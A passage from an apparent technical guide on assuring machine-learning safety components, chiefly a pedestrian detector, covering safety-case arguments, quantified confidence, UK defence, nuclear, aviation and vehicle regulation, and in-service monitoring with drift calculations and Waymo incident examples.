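Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes this search part of the safety case. Developers record each defeater and their response to it. They may refute the defeater with evidence, repair the argument, or accept a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. The goal is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. GSN has a dialectic extension for the same purpose, which lets a reviewer draw a challenge to any element on the diagram.

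In 2023, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a related check called a credibility assessment as part of its approach to safety cases. The assessment examines the argument from the top down and the evidence from the bottom up. For the detector, working from the top down could reveal that no claim covers people lying in the road, and working from the bottom up could reveal faulty scoring software.

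With all these approaches, nobody can show that the list of defeaters is complete. A team that writes its own defeaters may also choose ones that are easy to refute. It is safer to have outsiders write some of them, and to keep refuted defeaters on file so that later assessors can check the refutations.

Herd and Burton describe a method by Goodenough and colleagues that expresses confidence as the share of defeaters eliminated, such as three out of five. They warn that three out of five doesn't mean 60% confidence. The ratio also depends on how the team divides up the defeaters. Splitting one of the three eliminated defeaters into four smaller ones would change the ratio to six out of eight without any new evidence.

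*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) allows a challenge to move part of the belief in a claim to disbelief. A qualitative defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, so the numerical method is better for doubts that only weaken a claim, although someone has to decide how much belief to move.

### Diverse evidence when process records are missing

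The evidence for a detector bought from a supplier may fail the trustworthiness check because nobody kept records of how the detector was made. *Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence*, by Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1998), reports on a project that tried to improve assessment by combining several types of evidence. Standish (2020) applies this idea to British military software in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, a thesis sponsored by the defence laboratory Dstl. He argues that approvers who accept only process-based evidence may exclude some technical solutions.

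Standish built a tool that helps decision-makers assemble an argument from different kinds of evidence, such as test results, service history, source code analysis and staff competence. Users judge the characteristics of each item, and the tool represents their judgements in fuzzy logic, which allows an item to belong partly to more than one category. For example, a test report might be mostly "strong" but partly "moderate". The tool shows how confidence spreads through a collection of items and accounts for the cost and time of obtaining each one. It then searches for efficient combinations using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions.

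Standish applied the tool to several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to a full process-based approach. This is encouraging for buyers of existing software, but the equivalence depends on the judgements people enter into the tool. Equivalent compliance also doesn't show that software approved this way fails as rarely as software with complete records.

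The result also doesn't automatically apply to a trained model. Hawkins and Kelly emphasise that diversity helps only if each new item of evidence covers a limitation of the others. The buyer of a detector without training records could combine tests on newly recorded images, service history from similar streets and an outside team's search for clustered misses. These items assess performance in different ways, but none would be likely to reveal a backdoor, so that deficit would remain.

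### Common errors of judgement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because the people who write them set out to show that the system is safe. Herd and Burton describe a method by Ayoub and colleagues that counters this by making assessors rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of the argument is. For the detector, an assessor could write down which results would justify rejection before opening the test report. An assessor who had set the limit at two missed wheelchair users would find it harder to explain away three.

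Another error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the supplier and the buyer each report 6,000 encounters without a miss. If these are separate encounters, the 3/n rule gives a limit of one miss in 4,000. If both used the same recordings, the limit stays at one in 2,000, however many reports there are. Herd and colleagues use cumulative fusion for independent sources, so that each source reduces uncertainty, and averaging fusion for dependent ones. They call two opinions independent only if the bodies of information behind them don't overlap. The assessor therefore has to trace each report to its recordings, labels and software, because a result from the wrong operator looks just as plausible.

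Double counting can also make a component look worse. In an example by Herd and Burton, a network finds 470 of 480 construction-site signs, a recall of about 98%. They reduce this figure using a calibration score, which measures how well the network's stated probabilities match the outcomes, and recommend assuming a recall of at most 94%. But the score includes the errors on the ten missed signs, which already lowered the recall, so those misses count twice. This makes the estimate cautious, but it also makes the 94% hard to interpret.

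Errors in such calculations are easy to miss. In the same example, the formula for the uncertainty of the calibration score gives 2 / 482, or about 0.004, for 480 images, but the printed value is 0.0002. An assessor who receives a confidence figure should therefore ask for the calculation and repeat it.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

Supporters of quantified confidence are right that when an assessor calls the evidence "sufficient", readers can't see how much doubt remains about the labels. Herd and colleagues argue that a calculation makes the treatment of dependence and context explicit, and lets people test how the result changes with their assumptions. The 99.5% example supports this, since the ordinary confidence interval did not show that the supplier's figure mattered.

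The critics mainly object that the inputs are often guesses. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that requires a belief for every item at the bottom of the argument and a value for every link. Every claim above the bottom also needs a combination rule and a "leakage" value. An argument with 30 bottom items, ten intermediate claims and one top claim would need 92 such entries, few of which would come from measurements.

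Even measured inputs usually need some judgement. Herd and Heinemann start with a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The counts alone leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so Herd and Heinemann add more uncertainty to reflect doubts about the data set's quality. This is sensible, but the amount added is a matter of judgement, and it can matter more than the 2,440 observations.

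Multiplying confidence levels can also make a careful breakdown of a claim score worse than a vague assertion, even though assessors should reward the breakdown. If a claim depends on ten independent sub-claims, each with 95% confidence, multiplying them gives about 60%. An author who doesn't break the claim down may assign it 95%.

Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed techniques and showed they can produce implausible results. They concluded that quantitative methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. Some supporters of these methods accept much of this criticism. Burton and Herd acknowledge that the methods depend on subjective values and recommend combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence. Herd and Burton say further empirical work has to establish how well their distributions capture the real statistical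 uncertainty.

There is little published evidence on how closely independent assessors agree, even though a small disagreement can change whether a system meets its target. In the 99.5% example, one assessor might put the belief in representativeness at 0.99 and another at 0.95, and both could defend their choice. The first would calculate an expected recall of 98.8%, which is above the target, and the second 96.8%, which is below it.

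For now, the calculations are better for finding the most important doubt than for deciding whether to accept a component. A team can try this with little effort by having two assessors enter their values separately and compare them before seeing the result. If they disagree about representativeness, they should find out what each of them knows about the data. Averaging their values to 0.97 would give an expected recall of about 97.8% but leave the supplier's figure unexplained.

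## Taking the evidence to an approver

Assessors who disagree about the detector can go back to the data, but the approver, the regulator or senior official who can let a system into service, eventually has to decide. The approver can allow the requested use, allow it with operating limits, or refuse it. What the applicant has to provide depends on the industry, and much of what regulators have written about ML so far is guidance.

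### UK military aviation

The Military Aviation Authority's regulatory notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025) covers AI that can affect the flight path, propulsion or safety features of British military aircraft. The notice is guidance, and the existing design rules remain in force. The authority expects AI, like any other technology, to reach the required level of assurance through enough evidence of the right type. It accepts that, unless the rest of the system limits what the AI can do, nobody can yet prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and conventional software.

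For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item to propose how to assure the AI and seek the authority's agreement. Air traffic equipment has a similar procedure, and developers of uncertified drones should contact the authority early. Applicants can therefore settle the approach before they pay for most of the evidence.

The authority recommends that early applications use supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, with models that stay fixed after training and operate in a defined domain. Conventional safety monitors can then keep the whole system within bounds. A system that adapts in service would probably have an assurance deficit, which the applicant might have to offset with a manual override, a "kill switch" or restrictions on its use.

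If AI replaces or assists an existing system or a person, the applicant has to consider whether the old performance target is still acceptable. If it is, the applicant may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning no worse overall. But an overall comparison can hide a serious loss. Suppose human drivers fail to brake for one person in 10,000, whoever that person is. An automated vehicle fails to brake for one wheelchair user in 100 and one in 20,000 of everyone else, and wheelchair users make up 0.1% of encounters. Its overall failure rate is

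0.999 × 1/20,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 1/16,700.

The vehicle is safer than the drivers overall but 100 times as dangerous for wheelchair users. An approver should therefore ask whether the vehicle is as safe as the drivers for each group, as well as overall.

Sometimes an applicant can't comply because no suitable AI standard exists or the AI is too unpredictable. The authority still expects a safety case built on its fundamental principles, with evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and monitoring in service for signs that the system is unsafe. It considers testing in all foreseeable conditions infeasible and doesn't accept testing as a substitute for sound development. The applicant should acknowledge that the AI may behave abnormally and plan for it.

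### The defence directive behind the notice

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI throughout the ministry. It binds ministry staff, who pass its demands on to suppliers through contracts. "Must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. The directive doesn't mention the 4+1 principles, but many of its requirements fit under them:

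| Principle | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the hazards that AI introduces | Include data failures in that analysis, and state performance requirements alongside functional ones |
| 2 | Show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirements | Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| 3 | Test across the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | Provide evidence that the testing was sufficient |
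| 4 | Analyse failure modes, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain | Include protection against AI failure in the wider system |
| 4+1 | Match confidence to the reliance placed on the system | For major risks, record why AI is preferable to existing technology |

A team must therefore test the whole domain, but the directive only recommends that the team provide evidence that it has tested enough. The people who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Even the compulsory requirements are somewhat flexible. The ministry describes the directive as an "ideal end state", and a team that can't comply with a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the added risk. But the ministry must not adopt the AI if the uncertainty about assurance is too great.

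The level of approval depends on the ethical risk, which includes physical harm. Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and the organisation concerned handles lesser ones. The rating covers the risk that remains if the controls work as intended, so an untested emergency stop could lower both the rating and the seniority of the person who decides. An approver should check the evidence that the controls work before accepting the rating.

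In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the requirements of the JSP 936 directive and identified eight areas of difficulty. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation, but that applying it will take better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. They analysed the directive's text, so their findings indicate where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

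The Defence AI Centre has published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon calls an important indication of how the ministry expects developers to design AI and provide evidence for it. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a policy brief from the US think tank CSIS, recommends redesigning contracts to suit AI. The directive recommends considering access to data and algorithms in contracts but doesn't require it, so a buyer could still receive a detector without its training records.

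### UK nuclear regulation

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. Operators must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and regulators often judge this against established good practice. Good practice for AI is still emerging, so regulators and operators have used a regulatory sandbox to work through possible uses together before anyone seeks permission.

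ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), dated April 2026, reports on a seven-month project of this kind. ONR worked with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The operators were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point C, and the testing company TÜV SÜD and the University of York also took part. They discussed inspecting welds and characterising nuclear waste, with models that stay fixed after supervised training:

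| System | What the ML does | Target | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Finds defects in radiographs and grades them | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those defects and samples the cleared images |
| Sludge measurement | Estimates runniness from video of falling drops | Be right about at least two drops in every three | A qualified person decides how full to fill the storage skip |
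| Waste sorting | Identifies specific items by sight | Match the manual process, which has put no waste in the wrong category | A gamma detector checks the items identified |

The sludge target would be far too low for a pedestrian detector, but the sludge component only advises someone. The weld target is the current industry standard. A component can meet it by finding all of 29 independent defects, because one that detects 90% of defects would do so with a probability of only about 0.047 (0.9²⁹). But good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so even a small test set may take effort to collect. The developers train and test the weld component only on images of defects, so their tests can't measure how often it would reject a sound weld.

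The waste sorter currently detects about 80% of the items. As ONR describes the design, the gamma detector checks only items that the ML component has identified. The detector can catch a wrong choice but not a missed item, so the operator needs another way to deal with the remaining 20%.

For each application, the participants drafted part of a safety case around three claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them. The first two roughly cover Principles 1 to 3. Principle 4 has no separate claim, although the participants considered other layers of protection.

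ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with existing regulation, which is much weaker than approving them. Its findings are based on limited information and are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will assess any real application. In some of the examples, ML also played only a small part in the overall process, so the project provides less evidence about systems that depend heavily on ML.

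Operators remain legally accountable for components they buy, so they need enough expertise to judge them. They have to reassess a component before putting it to a new use, though lessons from the first use may speed this up. Where reliability is uncertain, ONR suggests starting with stricter controls and relaxing those that experience shows to be unnecessary.

### Civil aviation and road vehicles

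Much of the AI guidance for civil aircraft is still in draft. The table gives the latest published status of this guidance and of the main AI safety specification for cars. It is based on the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026), EUROCAE's *WG-114* and ISO (2024).

| Document | Latest status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published for comment June 2026 | Draft guidance |
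| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Published November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint EUROCAE and SAE process standard | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | None as a draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published December 2024, now due for revision | Voluntary specification |

Issue 2 covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to EASA's (2026) consultation announcement, the proposed new issue adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. An aircraft system as autonomous as the driverless car would therefore fall under guidance that is still a proposal.

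The proposed specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA intends them as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area. EASA's list of recent work from September 2026 includes only the first proposal.

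EASA has also suggested questions for aviation authorities to ask applicants, such as what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and whether the human role is realistic. It recommends early, non-binding technical discussions to avoid surprises during certification. The evidence it would expect also depends on how much people rely on a tool. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

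The joint process standard, from a committee created in 2019, has taken longer than planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave a publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE now expects to publish the standard at the end of December, with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of gaps for reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. The Military Aviation Authority already lists the standard among the guidance for applicants to consider, but applicants can't yet rely on a final text.

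A team working on cars can already use ISO/PAS 8800 to organise evidence about the detector. But ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and in March it recorded a proposed second part, on general requirements, as abandoned. The team should therefore record which edition it used and check its safety case again when the revision appears.

Vehicle makers also face new international rules, which the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules bind manufacturers in countries that apply them. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also lists virtual,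 track and road tests, a safety case and monitoring after release. The detector's evidence would form one part of that safety case, and following ISO/PAS 8800 wouldn't replace the rest.

### Flexible principles and fixed rules

The new UN rules are compulsory but leave much to judgement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft did not set a single performance threshold. A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer can therefore use a new kind of detector without waiting for a new test, but it can't be sure in advance that its evidence will be enough.

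ONR argues that goal-based regulation accommodates AI better than detailed rules, which need time to mature. The delays to the aviation standard support this. However, participants in the workshops behind *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* raised the problem of finding objective criteria for accepting a safety case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same result, but the two assessors who disagreed about representative data would not, so under flexible rules the decision could depend on which of them reviewed the case.

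The workshop participants also discussed intellectual property. A supplier could protect its own by hiding the inner part of a modular safety case from customers, but that part may contain the evidence an auditor needs. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, which adds to the cost of a flexible system.

Fixed rules make the outcome more predictable. A developer of weld inspection software knows that finding 29 out of 29 defects meets the 90% detection target. But if wormholes (long, narrow cavities in the weld) make up 5% of the defects, software that misses every wormhole and finds all the other defects still meets the target, with a detection rate of 95%. A rule requiring a pedestrian detector to be right in 99% of frames would have the same flaw.

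For now, flexible rules and early written agreement seem the better choice for ML components. The applicant and approver can agree on the groups to test, the allowed miss rates and the treatment of missing evidence before either knows the results. Early agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the results may still be bad. It also requires regulators who understand ML and have time for each project. ONR found that sandboxing needed dedicated funding, and it is considering a less demanding form of engagement.

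Private agreements could also lead approvers to treat similar products unequally. Approvers can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria they accept, without the applicant's confidential data. The UN's vehicle experts have drafted a guidance document that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, explains the rules with examples but adds no new obligations. Such examples could help manufacturers understand what evidence is enough without ruling out alternatives.

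Some requirements can become fixed rules now because they take little effort to meet and don't depend on the type of network. Applicants should always identify the exact model they tested, keep its test data separate from its training data, and report every test run.

### A one-page summary for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the team has corrected the labels and repeated its 6,000 encounters at enough different places to treat them as independent. It now asks for permission to operate without a driver. The approver receives this summary, with a reference to the full evidence for each entry:

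| Item | Summary |
|---|---|
| Requested use | City streets up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lamps, but not in dense fog |
| System | One fixed version of the detector, with a separate radar brake |
| Main claim | The detector misses at most one person in 2,000 encounters, overall and in each group |
| Principle 1 | Hazard log, outside review, and calculation of the limit from one failure to brake in 10 million hours |
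| Principle 2 | Corrected labels, coverage table and training log |
| Principle 3 | No misses in 6,000 encounters, scored by independent testers |
| Principle 4 | Failure analysis, and radar trials that include children between parked cars |
| Principle 4+1 | High confidence required, and not reached for the two deficits below |
| Open deficit A | No training images of people more than half hidden under street lamps at 23–37 metres |
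| Operating limit for A | 30 km/h after dark on streets that allow parking |
| Evidence for the limit | Braking tests, trials with mostly hidden people at close range, and tests of the software that enforces the limit |
| Condition for lifting it | New images and successful tests at the missing distances, and the approver's agreement |
| Open deficit B | Only 100 wheelchair users tested, which supports a miss rate below 3% but not one in 2,000 |
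| Operating limit for B | None found |

JSP 936 mentions limits based on place, time and function, and this speed limit combines all three. Conventional software can apply the limit using a map and a light sensor, so the limit doesn't depend on the model detecting that someone is hidden. The approver should also check what happens when the map is out of date or cars are parked illegally. In either case, the safest response is to apply the lower speed on every street after dark.

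The approver can check the chosen speed with a short calculation. The tracker's five detections take about half a second. The distance at which a person has to come into view is therefore

distance = speed × 0.5 s + stopping distance.

| Speed | Distance travelled during five frames | Stopping distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 23 m | 30 m |
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 10 m | 14 m |
| 20 km/h | 3 m | 5 m | 8 m |

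At 30 km/h, the detector can protect someone who appears 20 metres ahead, but not someone who steps out at 12 metres, even if it detects them in every frame. Recordings from the streets in question can show how often people appear that close. If it happens often, the approver could require 20 km/h or evidence that the radar brake responds sooner. The team also needs new trials at close range, where the coverage table has only 40 mostly hidden people.

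Deficit B has no similar solution. No simple sensor can detect that a wheelchair user is about to cross, and lowering the speed everywhere wouldn't help if the detector never recognises the person. The approver should therefore refuse driverless operation for now. A trial with a trained safety driver at the brake could go ahead, with the speed limit used for deficit A, if the team can show that the driver stays alert and reacts in time.

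Before applying again, the team should agree with the approver on what would close deficit B. Testing with 6,000 different wheelchair users is impractical. The approver might instead accept a test with several hundred, along with paired recordings of people with and without a wheelchair.

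## Keeping the evidence valid in operation

Suppose the approver allows a supervised trial in which 100 vehicles drive ten hours a day, each with a trained safety driver ready to brake. The limit of one missed person in 2,000 depends on estimates made before the trial, including that a vehicle has to brake for someone once in 1,000 hours and that the radar brake fails in at most a fifth of the encounters the detector misses. The team can confirm or refute both estimates only by measuring these rates in real driving.

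### Assumptions, indicators and triggers

The team lists the assumptions that the safety case makes under each principle. For each assumption, it sets an indicator that the fleet can measure, a trigger (the value at which someone has to act) and a response. The table gives one example per principle, with invented values.

| Principle | Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
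| 1 | A vehicle has to brake for a person once in 1,000 hours | Number of such encounters per month | 45 or more, when 30,000 hours of driving should produce 30 | Investigate and recalculate the detector's limit |
| 2 | The training images resemble the streets | Average image brightness on each street at night | A value outside the range in the training images | Investigate by labelling recordings from that street |
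| 3 | The detector misses at most one person in 2,000 | Misses in a labelled sample of recordings | A count that chance would produce less than 1% of the time | Restrict the speed in the affected conditions |
| 4 | The failure analysis found the important hazards | Dangerous events that are not in the hazard log | One event | Restrict driving in those conditions until the team understands the cause |
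| 4+1 | The evidence is about the model in service | Digital fingerprint of the model file | Any mismatch | Withdraw the vehicle |

The triggers for Principles 1 and 3 allow for chance, but the trigger for Principle 4 doesn't, because a single event is enough to prove that a dangerous behaviour exists.

Before the trial starts, the team should agree on how to respond to a breach and name the person who can restrict or stop the fleet. After a breach, people who would lose money by stopping can easily find reasons to wait for another month of data.

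Collisions should be rare, so the team also needs to collect near misses. These could include every time the radar triggers braking for a person without a bounding box, the safety driver takes over, or the vehicle stops less than a metre from someone. Takeovers depend partly on how cautious the driver is, so the team should replay each one to estimate what the vehicle would have done by itself.

Indicators should generally be rates rather than counts. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. A trigger based on the number of crashes would have signalled a problem even though crashes per mile were falling.

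Public statistics are also too slow for this purpose. Waymo (2025) published its crash data through the end of June on 16 September, 11 weeks after the period ended. An operator has to check its own recordings much sooner than that.

### Shadow mode

A team can collect field data on a component before the vehicle relies on it. In shadow mode, the component processes live sensor data on the vehicle, but its output does not affect the driving. The team records the output and compares it with a reference, such as the radar, the driver's actions or the detector already in service.

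Developers could run the pedestrian detector this way in ordinary cars with human drivers. It would encounter pedestrians in their usual clothes, at the places and times they normally walk, which is hard to reproduce in staged tests.

However, the comparison can reveal an error only when the two detectors disagree. If both miss a wheelchair user, nothing flags the mistake, so someone has to search a random sample of complete recordings for people neither detector found. Shadow mode also can't show how traffic would react. If the new detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the vehicle doesn't brake, so the team learns about the false detection but not whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

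### CUBICS and situations with little evidence

Field data usually contain a lot of driving in good weather and very little in bad. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that separates the two by dividing the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations.

For each situation, CUBICS counts the component's successes and failures and expresses the result in subjective logic, which represents a small amount of data as high uncertainty. If the situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations. For example, if the component fails to detect a person when the probability of rain is 80%, CUBICS adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to the failures in dry weather. It then estimates overall performance by weighting the result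 for each situation by how often that situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in which they knew the true failure rate for each situation. The estimates converged on these rates but stayed less certain for rarer situations. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

They then trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 images reserved for validation. Each labelled person counted as one trial.

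| Situation | People | Found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure hides both the low recall in fog and the lack of data behind it. Combining the situations with CUBICS also gives 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because some situations have little data and we don't know exactly how often each one occurs.

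Herd and colleagues' figures suggest that recall is inadequate in fog at dawn or dusk, although they list this among the situations where recall looks adequate but the data are thin. Even with only 22 people, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the pooled figure. (It would be wider if several of those people appeared in the same image.) A team with these results should restrict driving in such fog first and collect more data afterwards.

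The separate counts can also help when a vehicle moves to another city. If a tenth of all encounters there took place in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall would be about 61%. The team can calculate this by changing the weight given to each condition, whereas the pooled figure would stay at 65.3%.

The method still needs a trial on a live fleet, since the image set was fixed. As with scenario lists, each added condition multiplies the number of situations. The method treats all misses within a situation alike, so it can overlook a cluster of misses involving people in dark clothes. Herd and colleagues also warn that the method gives old observations the same weight as new ones. A detector with years of good results could therefore get worse without much effect on the estimate.

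### How long a change stays hidden

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a component's inputs or in its performance on them. Suppose the city replaces its street lamps with dimmer ones, and the detector starts to miss more people at night. The fleet has to brake for a person only about seven times a week, which is too few to reveal the change. The team therefore also counts people on the pavement who come within 37 metres of a vehicle at night, and labels 1,000 people a week. At the old miss rate of one in 2,000, it expects one miss every two weeks.

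If misses are independent, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution,

P(k misses) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!,

where λ is the expected number. The team sets each trigger so that an unchanged detector has less than a 1% chance of reaching it. It then calculates how many people it has to label after the change for a worse detector to have at least a 90% chance of reaching it.

| New miss rate | People to label | Misses expected without a change | Trigger | Delay |
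|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 | 20 | 32 misses | 40 weeks |
| 1 in 400 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 8 misses | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 200 | 2,000 | 1 | 5 misses | 2 weeks |

The team can detect a tenfold increase in two weeks, but a doubling can take most of a year to detect. If the team counted only people for whom the vehicle had to brake, detecting the doubling would take about 110 years. The faster method assumes that the dimmer lamps affect people on the pavement and people in the road equally, which the team has to check with staged encounters.

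A 40-week delay may be tolerable for the trial fleet. The fleet would have to brake for about 280 people in that time, and a detector that missed one person in 1,000 would probably detect all of them. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles would have to brake for 28,000 people in the same period, and the same detector would miss about 28 of them. The amount of labelling therefore has to grow with the fleet.

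Averages can also hide a local change. If only a tenth of the encounters happen under the new lamps and the miss rate there rises tenfold, the average rate doesn't quite double. The team would again need more than 40 weeks to notice.

The brightness indicator is much faster, because it can reach its trigger on the first night. The team can then take all 1,000 of its weekly labels from the affected streets and get a reliable answer in two weeks. The team still needs those labels, because dimmer images may not cause more misses.

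Other fields use fast indicators too. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of research on operating ML systems, describes a phishing detector whose monitors report drift within 18 seconds. It also cites work showing that some drift measures give an early warning while others accumulate steadier evidence. The team can find out which measures suit its detector by darkening old recordings before the trial and comparing the results.

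### Waymo's average and the construction zones

Waymo's fleet had a very good average safety record in 2026, but the average did not show a hazard in the fleet. Waymo reported that its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a reduction of 82%, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers.

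An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But the results varied by city, and in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

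On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and that another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break. Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective actions had followed. *Fortune* reported in November that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no collisions resulted.

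The crash rate and the closures are evidence under different principles. If the requirement is to injure fewer people than human drivers do, the 82% reduction supports a claim under Principle 3 that the cars meet it. Driving into a closure where people are working is hazardous behaviour under Principle 4, whether or not anyone gets hurt. After the May incidents revealed this hazard, it needed its own requirement under Principle 1, and the correction needed evidence under Principle 3. The November incidents indicate that the correction was insufficient.

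The crash rate could hardly have revealed this problem. Waymo (2026) had also reported an 82% reduction for the period through March, so the figure was the same before and after the May incidents. Even ten more injury crashes in construction zones would have lowered it only to 81%. Its relevance to freeways is also doubtful, because Waymo described the human benchmarks as surface-street benchmarks in an earlier version of its data page.

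A better indicator would be the share of construction closures that the cars enter by mistake. Three mistaken entries would be a much worse result in 30 closures than in 30,000. To support a limit of one mistaken entry in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an error. It could stage many of them with cones, lights and parked work vehicles, if the layouts varied enough.

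The ban raises a reasonable concern that passengers will return to cars driven by people, who crash more often. But that comparison doesn't establish how safe Waymo is on freeways, and without the ban, construction workers would bear a risk that had recurred after an attempted correction. The restriction was also narrow. Driverless rides on city streets continued, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing with trained specialists would also continue.

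Waymo went further than the order and paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The wider pause was sensible, since nothing suggests that the cause was specific to California. As the approver, the state also made lifting its restriction conditional on Waymo demonstrating effective corrective action.

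### What an update changes

Correcting a fault usually means changing the software. After each change, old evidence may no longer apply, depending on what it was about.

| Change to the pedestrian detector | Evidence that carries over | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with more wheelchair users | Hazard log, requirements and tests of the radar alone | Checks of the new images and labels, detector tests, and the share of misses in which the radar also fails |
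| New computer or conversion software | Records of the data and training | Comparison on the same images, frame rate under full load, and tests on the vehicle |
| New camera | Hazard log and most requirements | Nearly everything based on images from the old camera |
| New city | Records of how the team made the model | Domain description, hazard analysis, encounter rate, coverage table, and tests in conditions the old city lacked |

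A retrained detector misses different people, and the radar may miss more of them than it did of the people the old detector missed. The radar's share of failures is easy to overlook because the radar itself hasn't changed.

Test results for the old version can still support a claim about the new one if the team compares the two versions:

P(new version misses) ≤ P(old version misses) + P(new version misses someone the old one finds).

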